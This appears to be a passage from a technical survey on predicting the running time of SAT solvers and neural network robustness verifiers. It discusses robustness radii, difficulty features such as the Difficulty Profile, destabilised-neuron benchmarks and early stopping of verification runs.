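A regression on the logarithm of running time predicts a typical running time. The average is higher because long runs count for more in it, and this affects anyone who plans a budget. If the errors in log₁₀ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.47, the average is 1.8 times the predicted value. For Gurobi, whose error is 1.17, the average is about 38 times the predicted value.

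### One solver at a time

A model of one solver's running time is of little use for predicting another's. On the same 604 software verification formulas, MiniSat took an average of 0.89 seconds, SPEAR 60 seconds and CryptoMiniSat 486 seconds, although CryptoMiniSat had won an international SAT race in 2010. The random forests that predicted these times had errors of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.51 respectively. How hard a formula is therefore depends on the solver, and predicting a new solver's running time requires new training runs.

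Including the solver's settings among the inputs partly solves this problem. SPEAR has 26 settings, with about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations. Hutter and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,000 runs with different settings and formulas. Its error on verification formulas was 0.38 when only the settings were new and 0.45 when the formulas were new too. But this works only within a single program, and a new release with a different algorithm may behave unlike any combination of the old settings.

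### Formulas unlike the training set

Most of the accuracies above come from tests on instances drawn from the same set as the training data. A stricter test, which Hutter and colleagues did not run, would train on all families but one, such as hardware verification, and measure the error on the family left out. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) remarks that handmade features often fail to generalise between problem domains. Cameron and colleagues mention early results in which their networks' accuracy varied considerably between kinds of formula.

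Cameron and colleagues did measure the effect of a milder change, in formula size alone. They trained two kinds of network on 100-variable formulas and tested them on 600-variable ones. The network described above scored 81%, close to the 84% it achieved when trained on 600-variable formulas. A message-passing network, which applies the same layer repeatedly, scored 68%, compared with 82% when trained on the larger size. The two were about equally accurate when the training and test formulas had the same size, so testing only on that size would not have shown which network would stay accurate on larger formulas.

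Accurate predictions for formulas of new sizes can also depend on information that is missing in practice. When Xu and colleagues applied a model trained on 100-variable formulas to larger ones, they first rescaled each feature using its mean and standard deviation among formulas of the larger size. They could generate as many random formulas as they needed to calculate these statistics, but someone with a single formula of an unfamiliar kind has no sample to calculate them from.

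Prediction sometimes fails because a formula's features cannot be computed. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* cites a 2024 study in which Hadar Shavit and Holger Hoos found that SATzilla's original program could not compute its features for more than a fifth of modern competition formulas. Skenderi's curvature may give partial warning that a model will generalise poorly, since the average curvature of a set of formulas correlated well with how badly graph networks generalised to it, while the average clause density did not.

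## Are verification queries hardest near the robustness radius?

For a fixed network and image, we can gradually raise the perturbation radius ε of a robustness query from zero, just as we can raise the clause density of random 3-SAT. The property is true when ε is below the robustness radius r and false when ε is above it, because each input set contains all the smaller ones.

Running time should peak when the perturbation radius is near the robustness radius r. Well below r, few neurons are unstable and the margin stays far from zero, so a relaxation can prove the property without splitting. Well above r, counterexamples fill a large part of the input set, and an attack soon finds one. Just below r, the lowest margin is close to zero, so the relaxation has to be almost exact. Just above r, the counterexamples may occupy a tiny part of the input set, which an attack can miss. In these last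 two cases, the verifier has to rely mostly on branch and bound.

### A peak in a two-neuron network

A network with one input x can show this peak. Let the original input be x = 0 and the margin

m(x) = 3 − ReLU(x + 2) − 4 ReLU(−x − 0.2).

The margin is 1 at x = 0. It falls steadily to the right and reaches zero at x = 1. To the left, it rises to 1.2 at x = −0.2, then falls three times as fast and reaches zero at x = −0.6. The robustness radius is therefore 0.6.

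For ε between 0.2 and 2, the first neuron outputs at most 2 + ε and the second at most ε − 0.2, so interval bounds give m ≥ 1.8 − 5ε. These bounds prove the property only for ε below 0.36. A simple attack that starts at x = 0 and follows the slope moves right, so it finds no counterexample until ε reaches 1.

Suppose the verifier runs this attack first and then uses branch and bound with interval bounds. It tests the midpoint of each region and halves any region it cannot settle.

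| ε | Property | Interval bound on the margin | Regions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | True | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | True | −0.7 | 5 |
| 0.59 | True | −1.15 | 13 |
| 0.599 | True | −1.195 | 19 |
| 0.61 | False | −1.25 | 13 |
| 0.7 | False | −1.7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | False | −2.7 | 5 |
| 1.1 | False | −3.7 | 0 (the attack succeeds) |

Near the left end of the input set, the interval bound on a region of width w is too low by exactly w. The true lowest margin is 3(0.6 − ε), so the leftmost region must be narrower than this margin. At ε = 0.5 a width just under 0.3 is enough, but at ε = 0.599 it must be below 0.003. With a single input, making the region ten times narrower takes only three or four more halvings. With hundreds of inputs, a verifier may have to split along many of them, so the amount of computation can grow much faster.

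Whether queries just above r are hard depends on the attack. If the attack also started from ten random points, it would find a counterexample at ε = 0.61 about 98% of the time, because every start to the left of −0.2 leads to one. Then only the queries just below r would be hard.

### Robustness radii of trained networks

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) searched for the robustness radii of about 200 images of handwritten digits on each of 12 small networks. They used a grid of 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399 and a limit of one hour per query. Their search runs two queries at once, at different radii. If it finds a proof at the larger radius or a counterexample at the smaller one, it can cancel the other query, because that result settles both.

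In 61 of 2,301 cases (2.6%), timeouts or other failures left a gap of undecided radii between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample. Such gaps were more common for other networks, though the researchers used a different verifier for some of them. They occurred for 63% of test images on a fully connected traffic-sign network with about 6,000 neurons, and 78% on a convolutional digit network with about 8,000.

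Bosman, Berger and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of queries near the transition, but the percentages alone cannot show this. A proof at one radius settles all smaller radii, and a counterexample settles all larger ones. Any unanswered radius must therefore lie between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample, no matter which radii the verifier is slow on.

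The width of the gap is better evidence. For a fully connected digit network with about 3,000 neurons, the average gap was 0.003, compared with a grid spacing of 0.002 and an average proved radius of about 0.07, so the verifier failed only in a narrow band around r. The average gap was 0.016 for the convolutional digit network and 0.053 for a version of it trained to resist attacks. The latter gap is two-fifths of that version's average proved radius, so the hard band isn't always narrow. On two convolutional traffic-sign networks, every failure was an error rather than a timeout, so their wide gaps are not evidence about running time.

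The robustness radius varies a lot between images. On 11 of the 12 digit networks, it was consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Benchmarks that use one ε for all images therefore mix queries at very different distances from r. König, Bosman and colleagues used ε = 0.012 for every image in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification* (2023). Of the 2,500 queries on ReLU networks for digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of five verifiers, but only 42 were solved by all five. At ε = 0.012, two of the networks that Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied were robust on 93% and 100% of the training images they had classified correctly. If the other networks are similar, the property was true in most of these queries, and many were still too hard for some verifiers.

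### Running times as the radius grows

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the transition directly in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*. Warm-starting means reusing parts of an earlier search, here the search tree and the extra constraints the solver had derived. Using ten digit images and three small networks, they first tried 20 radii, 0.02 apart. They then moved towards the transition from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query reached its one-hour time limit.

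Of the 798 queries, 285 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 3 in an error, while 474 timed out. The researchers noticed many timeouts around the transition, but most queries whose property they expected to be false also timed out. SYMPHONY, their general-purpose mixed-integer solver, has no attack. The timeouts on these queries therefore fit the two-neuron example, where the computation needed falls quickly above r only if the verifier has a good attack. The counts do not show how the computation needed varies with radius, because the researchers deliberately placed more queries near the transition.

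Warm-starting helped most with true properties. When the solver reused the search from a proved radius to check another radius, the average time fell from 538 seconds to 16 on one network, from 730 to 83 on another and from 503 to 21 on the third. Starting from the nearest proved radius also solved 170 queries that had timed out. A search for r could therefore approach it from below in small steps, reusing the previous search at each step. Reusing a search that had ended in a counterexample slowed other queries with counterexamples from 142 seconds to 731. Bosman, Liu and colleagues warn that SYMPHONY is not a state-of-the-art baseline, so a modern verifier may gain less.

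*FocusBranch* (2026) measures running times at increasing radii for a different kind of robustness, in which ε is the number of pixels that may change, by any amount. The tests skip images with a known counterexample at or below the chosen radius, so they mostly cover the true side of the transition. These are the results for a network with 512 neurons:

| Pixels changed | Images tested | Images proved robust | Time (s) |
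|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 46 | 29 | 53.7 |

The time rises steeply, as expected if queries get harder as ε approaches r. But the number of possible sets of pixels also grows with ε, which would increase the time even for an image with a very large robustness radius. Ordinary robustness queries have the same problem, because a larger ε makes more neurons unstable. Separating the two effects would require comparing images with different robustness radii at the same ε.

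Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) also drew on the idea of a phase transition, but without using the robustness radius, when they chose hard queries for testing their verifier, VeriStable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* cites a 1994 paper by Ian Gent and Toby Walsh on the SAT phase transition to support the point that even large problems can be very easy. The researchers did not look for a critical parameter. They generated 608 queries from 38 networks and 16 properties with varying images and radii, ran two leading verifiers for 200 seconds each, and discarded every query that either one solved.

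Verifiers later proved the property in 51 of the 90 remaining queries, and the other 39 are unresolved. None of the 90 has a known counterexample, which fits the idea that the property tends to be true in the hardest queries, although it may be false in some of the 39. Which queries remained also depends on the verifiers used to filter them. With a 900-second limit, VeriStable solved 48 of the 51, while the older verifier NeuralSAT solved 4.

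### Queries at the exact radius

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs queries whose correct answers are known in advance. One of its methods computes the robustness radius r exactly by mixed-integer programming. For each wrong class, the program finds the smallest change to the input that gives this class at least as high a score as the correct one. The size of the smallest of these changes is r, so the property is true for any ε below r.

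Five verifiers were run on 31 true queries made this way, with a limit of ten minutes per query. NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly, nnenum 24, and α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT 19 each. Timeouts do not explain all the failures. PyRAT averaged 99 seconds per query, or about 51 minutes in total, which leaves room for at most five timeouts. At least seven of its 12 failures must therefore have ended before the limit.

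Several verifiers reported counterexamples when ε was 0.999 times r, although none exist at that radius. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false counterexamples in their tests to numerical tolerances, the small errors that a program accepts when it checks a constraint. In the two-neuron network, the lowest margin at 0.999 times r is 0.0018, compared with 1 at the original input, so even a small tolerance could make a true property appear false. In a separate test with ε above r, one popular verifier certified false properties because of a bug that its developers have since fixed.

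These errors matter for predicting running times. If a verifier quickly returns a false counterexample to a hard query, a model trained on its running times would learn to treat that query as easy. Users rarely need this much precision. If r is 0.05, 0.999 times r is only 0.00005 smaller than r, about an eightieth of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

### How this differs from the SAT threshold

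The SAT threshold describes the share of satisfiable formulas in a random ensemble. For a single network and image, no probability is involved, and the answer to the verification query changes once, at the robustness radius r.

The share of images that are robust falls gradually as ε increases, so no single critical ε applies to all images or all networks. Of the training images that one network classified correctly in Bosman, Berger and colleagues' study, 93% were robust at ε = 0.012 and 66% at ε = 0.04. For another network, the share fell from 100% to 49%.

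Finding a formula's clause density only requires counting, and the same threshold applies to all large random 3-SAT formulas. The robustness radius, however, has to be computed for each image. An ordinary binary search over the 200 radii should need at most eight queries, but Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that it took 12.7 on average because some went unanswered. The search used 10,162 seconds of processor time per image, or nearly three hours, on networks that are tiny by current standards. Computing r exactly to predict one query's running time would usually take longer than running the query.

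No one appears to have published a threshold theorem for neural network verification, or an experiment measuring how the difficulty of verifying random networks changes as ε passes a critical value. Soltanalian's theorem on random noise is about networks that encode formulas and does not identify a threshold. The peak near r is therefore plausible, but experiments support it only partially.

### Bracketing the radius cheaply

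A user can roughly bound r without computing it. The largest ε at which a relaxation proves the property is a lower bound, and the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds is an upper bound. Each takes a series of quick computations and no branching.

In the two-neuron network, interval bounds and the simple attack place r between 0.36 and 1. Better versions of both methods place it very close to 0.6, because the triangle relaxation proves the property for every ε below 0.6 and an attack with ten random starts usually succeeds just above it. On trained networks, the gap between the lower and upper bounds can stay wide. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis*, raised the lower bound by a factor of up to 3.31 compared with earlier methods, by accepting results that hold with at least 99% confidence instead of certainty.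 Where the gain was that large, the earlier lower bound is probably less than a third of r. The upper bound can also be too high, because an attack can miss a counterexample, as it did for Gowal and colleagues' image of an eight.

Suppose that for some image a relaxation proves robustness up to ε = 0.02 and an attack succeeds at 0.05. Queries at 0.015 and 0.06 will finish in seconds, because the relaxation settles the first and the attack settles the second. A query at 0.03 could take seconds or exceed any practical limit. With these bounds, a binary search for r to within 0.002 using a complete verifier needs about four queries instead of eight, but the bounds eliminate only the easy queries.

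Knowing an image's robustness radius r for one network also gives a rough guess for another network, but not a bound. Bosman, Berger and colleagues compared how pairs of networks ranked the same images by robustness radius. The average rank correlation was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation tended to be higher for networks with similar architectures.

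Users who can choose ε may be able to avoid the hard band by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee. In the two-neuron network, lowering ε from 0.599 to 0.5 reduces the number of regions from 19 to 5. If a regulation or a physical limit such as sensor error fixes ε, some images may fall inside the band.

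## Which measurable features of a query make verification slow?

Computing an image's robustness radius usually takes longer than the query it would help to predict, so a useful forecast needs faster measurements. Early experiments showed that the number of neurons, which is the easiest feature to measure, is a poor predictor of verification time.

### Networks of the same size

Tjeng and colleagues verified robustness at ε = 0.1 for five classifiers of handwritten digits. Some were trained adversarially, on images altered by an attack. The others had certified training, which optimises both accuracy and provable bounds on the network's behaviour. A class counts as ruled out if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class. All figures are averages per image.

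| Network | ReLU neurons | Unstable | Classes ruled out | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

The first two networks differ only in their training, but verifying the second took 39 times as long per image. The solver hit its 20-minute limit on 3% of the second network's images, so the true ratio is higher. The slowest network to verify has 500 neurons, about a hundredth as many as the largest.

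Tjeng and colleagues concluded that verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons and on how many classes remain possible than on the total number of neurons. But neither the number nor the share of unstable neurons alone predicts the time across these networks. The last network has slightly fewer unstable neurons than the large convolutional one but took almost seven times as long. The third network was 13 times slower than the first, although only 0.6% of its neurons are unstable, compared with 2.5% in the first. With only five networks, each trained differently, these averages can suggest which features matter but cannot separate their effects.

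### The Difficulty Profile

In May 2026, Troxell and colleagues proposed the Difficulty Profile, five measurements of a robustness query that need no access to a verifier's internals. Three use gradients or margins at inputs sampled from the input set, some uniformly and some close to its edge.

The smallest sampled margin is

M = min m(xᵢ).

A small positive M suggests that a counterexample is near, and a negative M means that sampling has already found one. A large M does not prove that the property holds, because the samples can miss the lowest point.

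The relative gap of the interval bounds is

G = (M − L)/(|M| + η),

where L is the lower bound on the margin from interval bound propagation and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. G measures how much of the margin a coarse relaxation loses. When M is positive and η is negligible, G is below 1 exactly when L is positive, which means that the interval bounds already prove the property.

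The unstable fraction U is the share of ReLU neurons that are unstable under interval bounds. For smooth activation functions, a neuron counts as unstable if the slope of its activation varies by more than a fixed amount over the neuron's range.

Local-region complexity is meant to detect how many different linear pieces the margin has on the input set. At each sample, one computes the gradient of the margin, divides it by the size of the largest gradient in the input set, and rounds every entry to a grid of width τ. Then

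A = log(number of different rounded gradients).

U is the number of neurons that might switch, and A measures how many combinations of behaviour appear in the samples. N samples can give at most N different gradients, so A never exceeds log N, however many pieces there are.

Troxell and colleagues motivate A with a theorem about smooth networks. The ideal quantity would be the logarithm of the smallest number of convex pieces on which linear functions approximate the margin to within a tolerance set by τ. For d inputs, this is at most about

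d log(1 + √(2b/τ)),

where b is a bound on how fast the gradient changes, multiplied by ε and divided by the size of the largest gradient. If the gradient is constant, b is zero and one piece is enough. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps between pieces, so the theorem does not apply there and A is only an empirical count.

The effective gradient dimension is the average over the samples of

D = (sum of |gᵢ|)² / (sum of gᵢ² + η),

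where g₁, g₂, … are the entries of the margin's gradient. It estimates how many inputs the margin depends on. A gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 1.6 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4. If only a few inputs matter, a verifier can split their ranges and make quick progress. If hundreds matter equally, no single split helps much.

For the two-neuron network from the previous section, with margin m(x) = 3 − ReLU(x + 2) − 4 ReLU(−x − 0.2), the components have the following values if the samples include both ends of the input interval.

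| ε | M | L | G | U | Regions examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.59 | 0.03 | −1.15 | 39 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.599 | 0.003 | −1.195 | 399 | 0.5 | 19 |

Only M and G change as verification gets harder. One of the two neurons is unstable at every radius in the table, so U stays at ½ while the number of regions rises from 1 to 19. The margin has a slope of 3 to the left of −0.2 and −1 to the right, so A is log 2 throughout. D is 1 because there is only one input.

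However, they are not independent. Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.599, the amount lost by the interval bounds, M − L, grows only from 1 to about 1.2, but G rises more than a hundredfold because its denominator, M, falls a hundredfold. M also depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies M by 100 and hardly changes the other four components, but it doesn't make the property any easier to prove.

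### Tests on queries with known answers

Troxell and colleagues needed queries with known answers to test the profile. Ladner and colleagues note that for most benchmarks, nobody knows the correct answers in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) had addressed a related problem, how to catch verifiers that certify false properties. Its queries use networks trained to have hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that certifies a property with such a counterexample must be wrong.

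Troxell and colleagues built 225 queries of the opposite kind, whose properties are true by construction. They used nine methods, including the one behind the exact-radius queries described earlier. For most of the queries, a proof guarantees the answer. For 22 polynomial networks, whose activation function is a power such as z¹⁰, a numerical search from 50 random starting points found no change of class inside the input set, which is good evidence but not a proof.

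They ran five verifiers on a server with 32 processor cores and a limit of ten minutes per query.

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The verifiers also ran on two public benchmarks with a six-minute limit. No verifier solved more than 47 of the 90 queries on fully connected digit classifiers (MNIST_fc) or more than 20 of the 30 on convolutional image classifiers (oval21).

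For each component of the profile, Troxell and colleagues computed an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen query that timed out has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved query. An AUC of 0.5 means the component does not separate the two groups. For M, a useful AUC would be below 0.5, because queries with small margins should be the hard ones.

An AUC measures each component separately, but their effects can depend on one another. When D was small, the share of timeouts hardly changed with U. A plausible reason is that a verifier can split the ranges of the few inputs that matter, which makes many unstable neurons stable at once. When the margin depends on many inputs, this takes too many splits, and the verifier has to handle the neurons one by one.

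On the public benchmarks, extreme values of single components coincided with hard queries. The last 16 queries of MNIST_fc all had G above 200,000, several orders of magnitude higher than the other queries, and Troxell and colleagues attribute their difficulty mainly to loose interval bounds. On oval21, queries 10 to 16 all had D above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on MNIST_fc, and no more than two verifiers proved any of them.

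Both observations have other possible explanations. MNIST_fc contains networks with two, four and six hidden layers, and interval bounds loosen with depth, so a huge G may partly reflect depth. D cannot exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for the colour images oval21 uses, so no MNIST_fc query could have reached a D of 1,000.

Pooling different constructions creates a similar problem for the AUCs. If one construction tends to produce both high D and many timeouts, D will appear to predict timeouts even if it has no effect within that construction. Troxell and colleagues did not combine the five components into a model and test it on new queries, and they do not claim that the profile contains everything that helps predict running time.

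They tried about twenty other measurements and dropped them, usually because they were only weakly related to running times or timeouts. They dropped the number of parameters because it "does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones", and depth because it makes queries hard only through effects that the profile already measures. Estimates of curvature were noisy, and estimates of the margin's steepest possible slope were too loose. Some products of components, such as loose bounds combined with many unstable neurons, added little and were harder to interpret.

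Using the fraction U instead of the number of unstable neurons is more doubtful. Troxell and colleagues preferred the fraction because it adjusts for network size, but the number of cases a verifier may face depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the fraction. A network with 20 unstable neurons out of 100 has at most about a million cases, while one with 1,000 out of a million can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

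### Queries that isolate a cause

A constructed query can make one difficulty worse while the correct answer stays the same. One construction uses pairs of neurons that can never both be inactive. For an original input x₀, a direction w and a number γ > 0, the pre-activations of a pair are

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀).

The two values in each pair always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The network takes the larger ReLU output of each pair, and the correct class's score is the smallest of these outputs across all pairs. Every other class scores zero, so the margin is at least γ for every input.

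Suppose there is one input, with x₀ = 0, w = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. Both pre-activations range from −0.4 to 0.6, so both neurons are unstable. The larger output is 0.1 + |x|, which is at least 0.1. Interval bounds treat the neurons separately and allow both to output zero, so they cannot prove that the margin is positive.

A relaxation that accounts for the shared input gives a tighter bound. A ReLU's output is never less than its pre-activation, so the larger of the two outputs is at least (z₁ + z₂)/2 = γ. This gives the correct bound for a pair without splitting, although taking the smallest value over many pairs can loosen it. The five verifiers performed very differently on the 14 queries of this kind, which had between 2 and 128 pairs. PyRAT proved all 14 in an average of 21 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2, while nnenum could not process the networks.

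The construction shows that links between neurons can make a verifier fail. G, U and D all became large as these queries became harder, so the construction cannot show which of the three components best measures the problem.

The corner queries come closer to varying only one component. The correct class scores zero and each competitor scores h(x) − β, where h is a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights. Because h is convex, it reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Evaluating h at every corner and setting β to the largest value plus γ therefore guarantees that the correct class beats every competitor by at least γ throughout the box. Letting h depend on only some of the inputs keeps the number of corners manageable.

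For example, let h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose the query is whether h ≤ β. The maximum of h is 2, so we set β = 2 + γ. Interval bounds are computed for each ReLU separately, so they allow both to equal 2 at once, which gives h = 4. With γ = 0.1, the true lowest margin is 0.1 but the interval bound is −1.9. The gap of 2 is 20 times the true margin, so G = 20. Multiplying the weights inside the ReLUs by 1,000 while keeping γ at 0.1 raises G to 20,000, although the network still has the same two unstable neurons and the same linear regions.

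In the 22 corner queries, this multiplier and the number of ReLUs varied widely. Verifiers slowed down or timed out as G grew, although A was zero and D was close to zero. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each proved 19 of the 22, and Marabou proved 12. The formula for D gives a value below 1 only where the gradient is almost zero, so the margin must have been nearly flat at the sampled inputs, and the gradients there did not predict the slowdown.

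The example changes more than looseness, because larger weights with the same γ are equivalent to the original weights with a margin a thousand times smaller. M depends on the scale of the scores, so it stays at 0.1 in both cases and does not reflect this difference.

Another construction shows that depth alone need not slow a verifier down. Its first layers map the whole input set to a single point, which then passes through a further network of up to 50 layers. All the neurons in these later layers are stable because they always receive the same values. Four verifiers proved all five such queries in an average of less than six seconds. The fifth verifier, nnenum, did not support the networks.

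The tests on polynomial networks change one setting at a time and run α,β-CROWN on five queries per setting, with a five-minute limit. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 300 or the number of hidden neurons from 50 to 500 caused no timeouts, and the average time stayed between 6 and 10 seconds. The distance between the edge of the input set and a known point where the class changes mattered much more. At a distance of 0.005 no query timed out, at 0.001 one did, and at 0.0001 four did. Raising the power in the activation function from 16 to 22 increased the timeouts from none to three. The samples are tiny and the networks unusual, but the results agree with the other evidence that size matters less than closeness to a counterexample.

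### Making stable neurons unstable

Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), changed the number of unstable neurons without changing what the network computes. Their program, ReluSplitter, takes a neuron with pre-activation z between l and u, picks a number τ between l and u, and replaces the neuron with three others. In the simplest version these compute

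a = ReLU(z − τ), b = ReLU(τ − z), and ReLU(a − b + τ).

If z is above τ, then a = z − τ and b = 0. If z is below τ, then a = 0 and b = τ − z. Either way, a − b + τ = z, so the third neuron outputs what the original did. But a and b are both unstable, because z can lie on either side of τ.

In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1 ranges from 3 to 7, so the original neuron is stably active. With τ = 4.5, a's pre-activation ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and b's from −2.5 to 1.5. A triangle relaxation now loses precision. When z is 4.5, it allows the third neuron to output anything from about 3.56 to 5.44. A verifier may have to split on a or b to recover the precision it had on the original neuron without splitting.

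This change tests the Difficulty Profile quite precisely because only U can change. The function stays the same, so M, A and D do too. Interval bounds also stay the same, because a − b + τ still ranges from 3 to 7. But U can move in the wrong direction. The example network has three hidden neurons, two of them unstable. After the split it has seven, four of them unstable, because ReluSplitter also adds neurons that pass the other values through the extra layer. U therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.57 even though the number of unstable neurons doubles.

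Extra neurons might slow a verifier down even if they are stable, so Li and Nguyen built a baseline of the same size. In this baseline, a and b are scaled copies of the original neuron whose outputs add up to the original's. If the original neuron is stable, both copies are too.

They applied both changes to the first ReLU layer of networks from four benchmarks. The verifiers had solved all the original queries within one or two minutes, and the modified versions had three times the original time limit. The table shows each modified query's running time as a multiple of the original's.

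| Benchmark | Verifier | Baseline, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| MNIST_fc | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST_fc | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| MNIST_fc | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| MNIST_fc | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
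| oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

On most benchmarks, the baseline took about as long as the original, while the destabilised network took several times as long. The medians are much lower than the means because many queries were so easy that loading the program and the network took most of the time. Harder queries slowed down more. The time limit also makes the slowdown look smaller than it is. Li and Nguyen took 55 destabilised queries from oval21 and SRI ResNet that had timed out and reran them with a limit of 20 minutes. Only 7 finished, although the originals had all taken less than two minutes.

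Li and Nguyen also proposed a benchmark of this kind for the annual verification contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes it as a set of original queries and their destabilised versions. The 2026 contest also included such a benchmark.

### Correlation and cause

Li and Nguyen's comparison is the best evidence that unstable neurons themselves slow verifiers down, because ReluSplitter keeps the function, the input set and the property fixed, and the baseline also controls for size. The two small convolutional networks of Tjeng and colleagues differ in their weights, margins and bounds as well as in the number of unstable neurons, so any of these could explain the difference in verification time.

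The instability this experiment adds is artificial, though. Exactly one of a and b is active except where z = τ, so a verifier that detected this pattern could undo the change and avoid the slowdown. In a trained network, an unstable neuron usually reflects a real bend in the function, which no such simplification can remove. The experiment shows that instability can slow verification, but the slowdown may differ in size for networks whose instability comes from training.

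The effect of instability also depends on the query and the verifier. Destabilising ACAS Xu networks made no difference to α,β-CROWN on average but nearly tripled Marabou's mean time. These networks have five inputs, so D is at most 5. Troxell and colleagues found that instability matters little when D is small, which fits the result for α,β-CROWN but not the one for Marabou, perhaps because Marabou splits these queries differently.

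Some differences in running time come from how a network represents its function. α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the SRI ResNet baseline networks but quickly solved both the original and the destabilised versions. This may be partly because ReluSplitter changes whole filters in convolutional networks, so the baseline also duplicates outputs that were already unstable. But that cannot explain why the destabilised versions were faster. Marabou, however, solved the MNIST_fc baseline networks faster than the smaller originals.

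A feature can help to predict running times without causing them. If deep networks in some benchmark always have loose bounds, depth will predict timeouts there as well as G does. Depth will give wrong predictions for a network like the one with 50 stable layers, which is deep but doesn't have loose bounds. A model trained on one family of queries can rely on either feature, and only tests on a different family will show whether it relies on the right one.

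## How well can a verifier's timeouts be predicted?

SAT researchers predicted running times most successfully when they combined many features in one model. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) did the same for verification queries in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. They describe their study as the first to apply running-time prediction to neural network verification, but Kareem (2023) had already fitted such models to one kind of verifier in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, a master's thesis that König and Hoos helped to supervise.

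Kaulen, König and Hoos wanted to save computing time by recognising early which queries would time out and stopping them.

### Stopping a run early

Each query had a limit of 600 seconds. Every 10 seconds, a random forest estimated whether the verifier would answer in the time left. If its confidence in a timeout exceeded a threshold θ, the program stopped the verifier and returned "unknown". Stopping a query by mistake loses its answer but cannot produce a false certificate, so the verifier stays sound.

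Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate forest for each checkpoint, using the training queries' features at that checkpoint and whether the verifier eventually solved each query. They included queries solved before the checkpoint, with their features from when the verifier solved them. Each forest had 200 trees and θ was 0.99, so in practice at least 199 trees had to predict a timeout.

Static features, which stay the same throughout a run, include the margin at the original input, the margin at the best input an initial attack found, the bounds from the first relaxations and the number of unstable neurons. Dynamic features, which describe the progress of branch and bound, include the number of branches so far, the share already proved, the depth of the search tree, the current bounds on the margin and the time the graphics processor (GPU) took on the last batch of branches.

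### Results on eleven benchmarks

The tests covered three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval) and 11 benchmarks, each with a single network. Some verifiers could not process some networks, which left 27 pairings of verifier and benchmark. Five benchmarks used the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images as queries, as a user measuring a network's robustness might. The other six followed the rules of the annual verification contest, and four of those six leave out queries that an attack or a quick relaxation can settle.

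Kaulen and colleagues recorded every run in full and then worked out when their method would have stopped it. For each pairing, they split the queries into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

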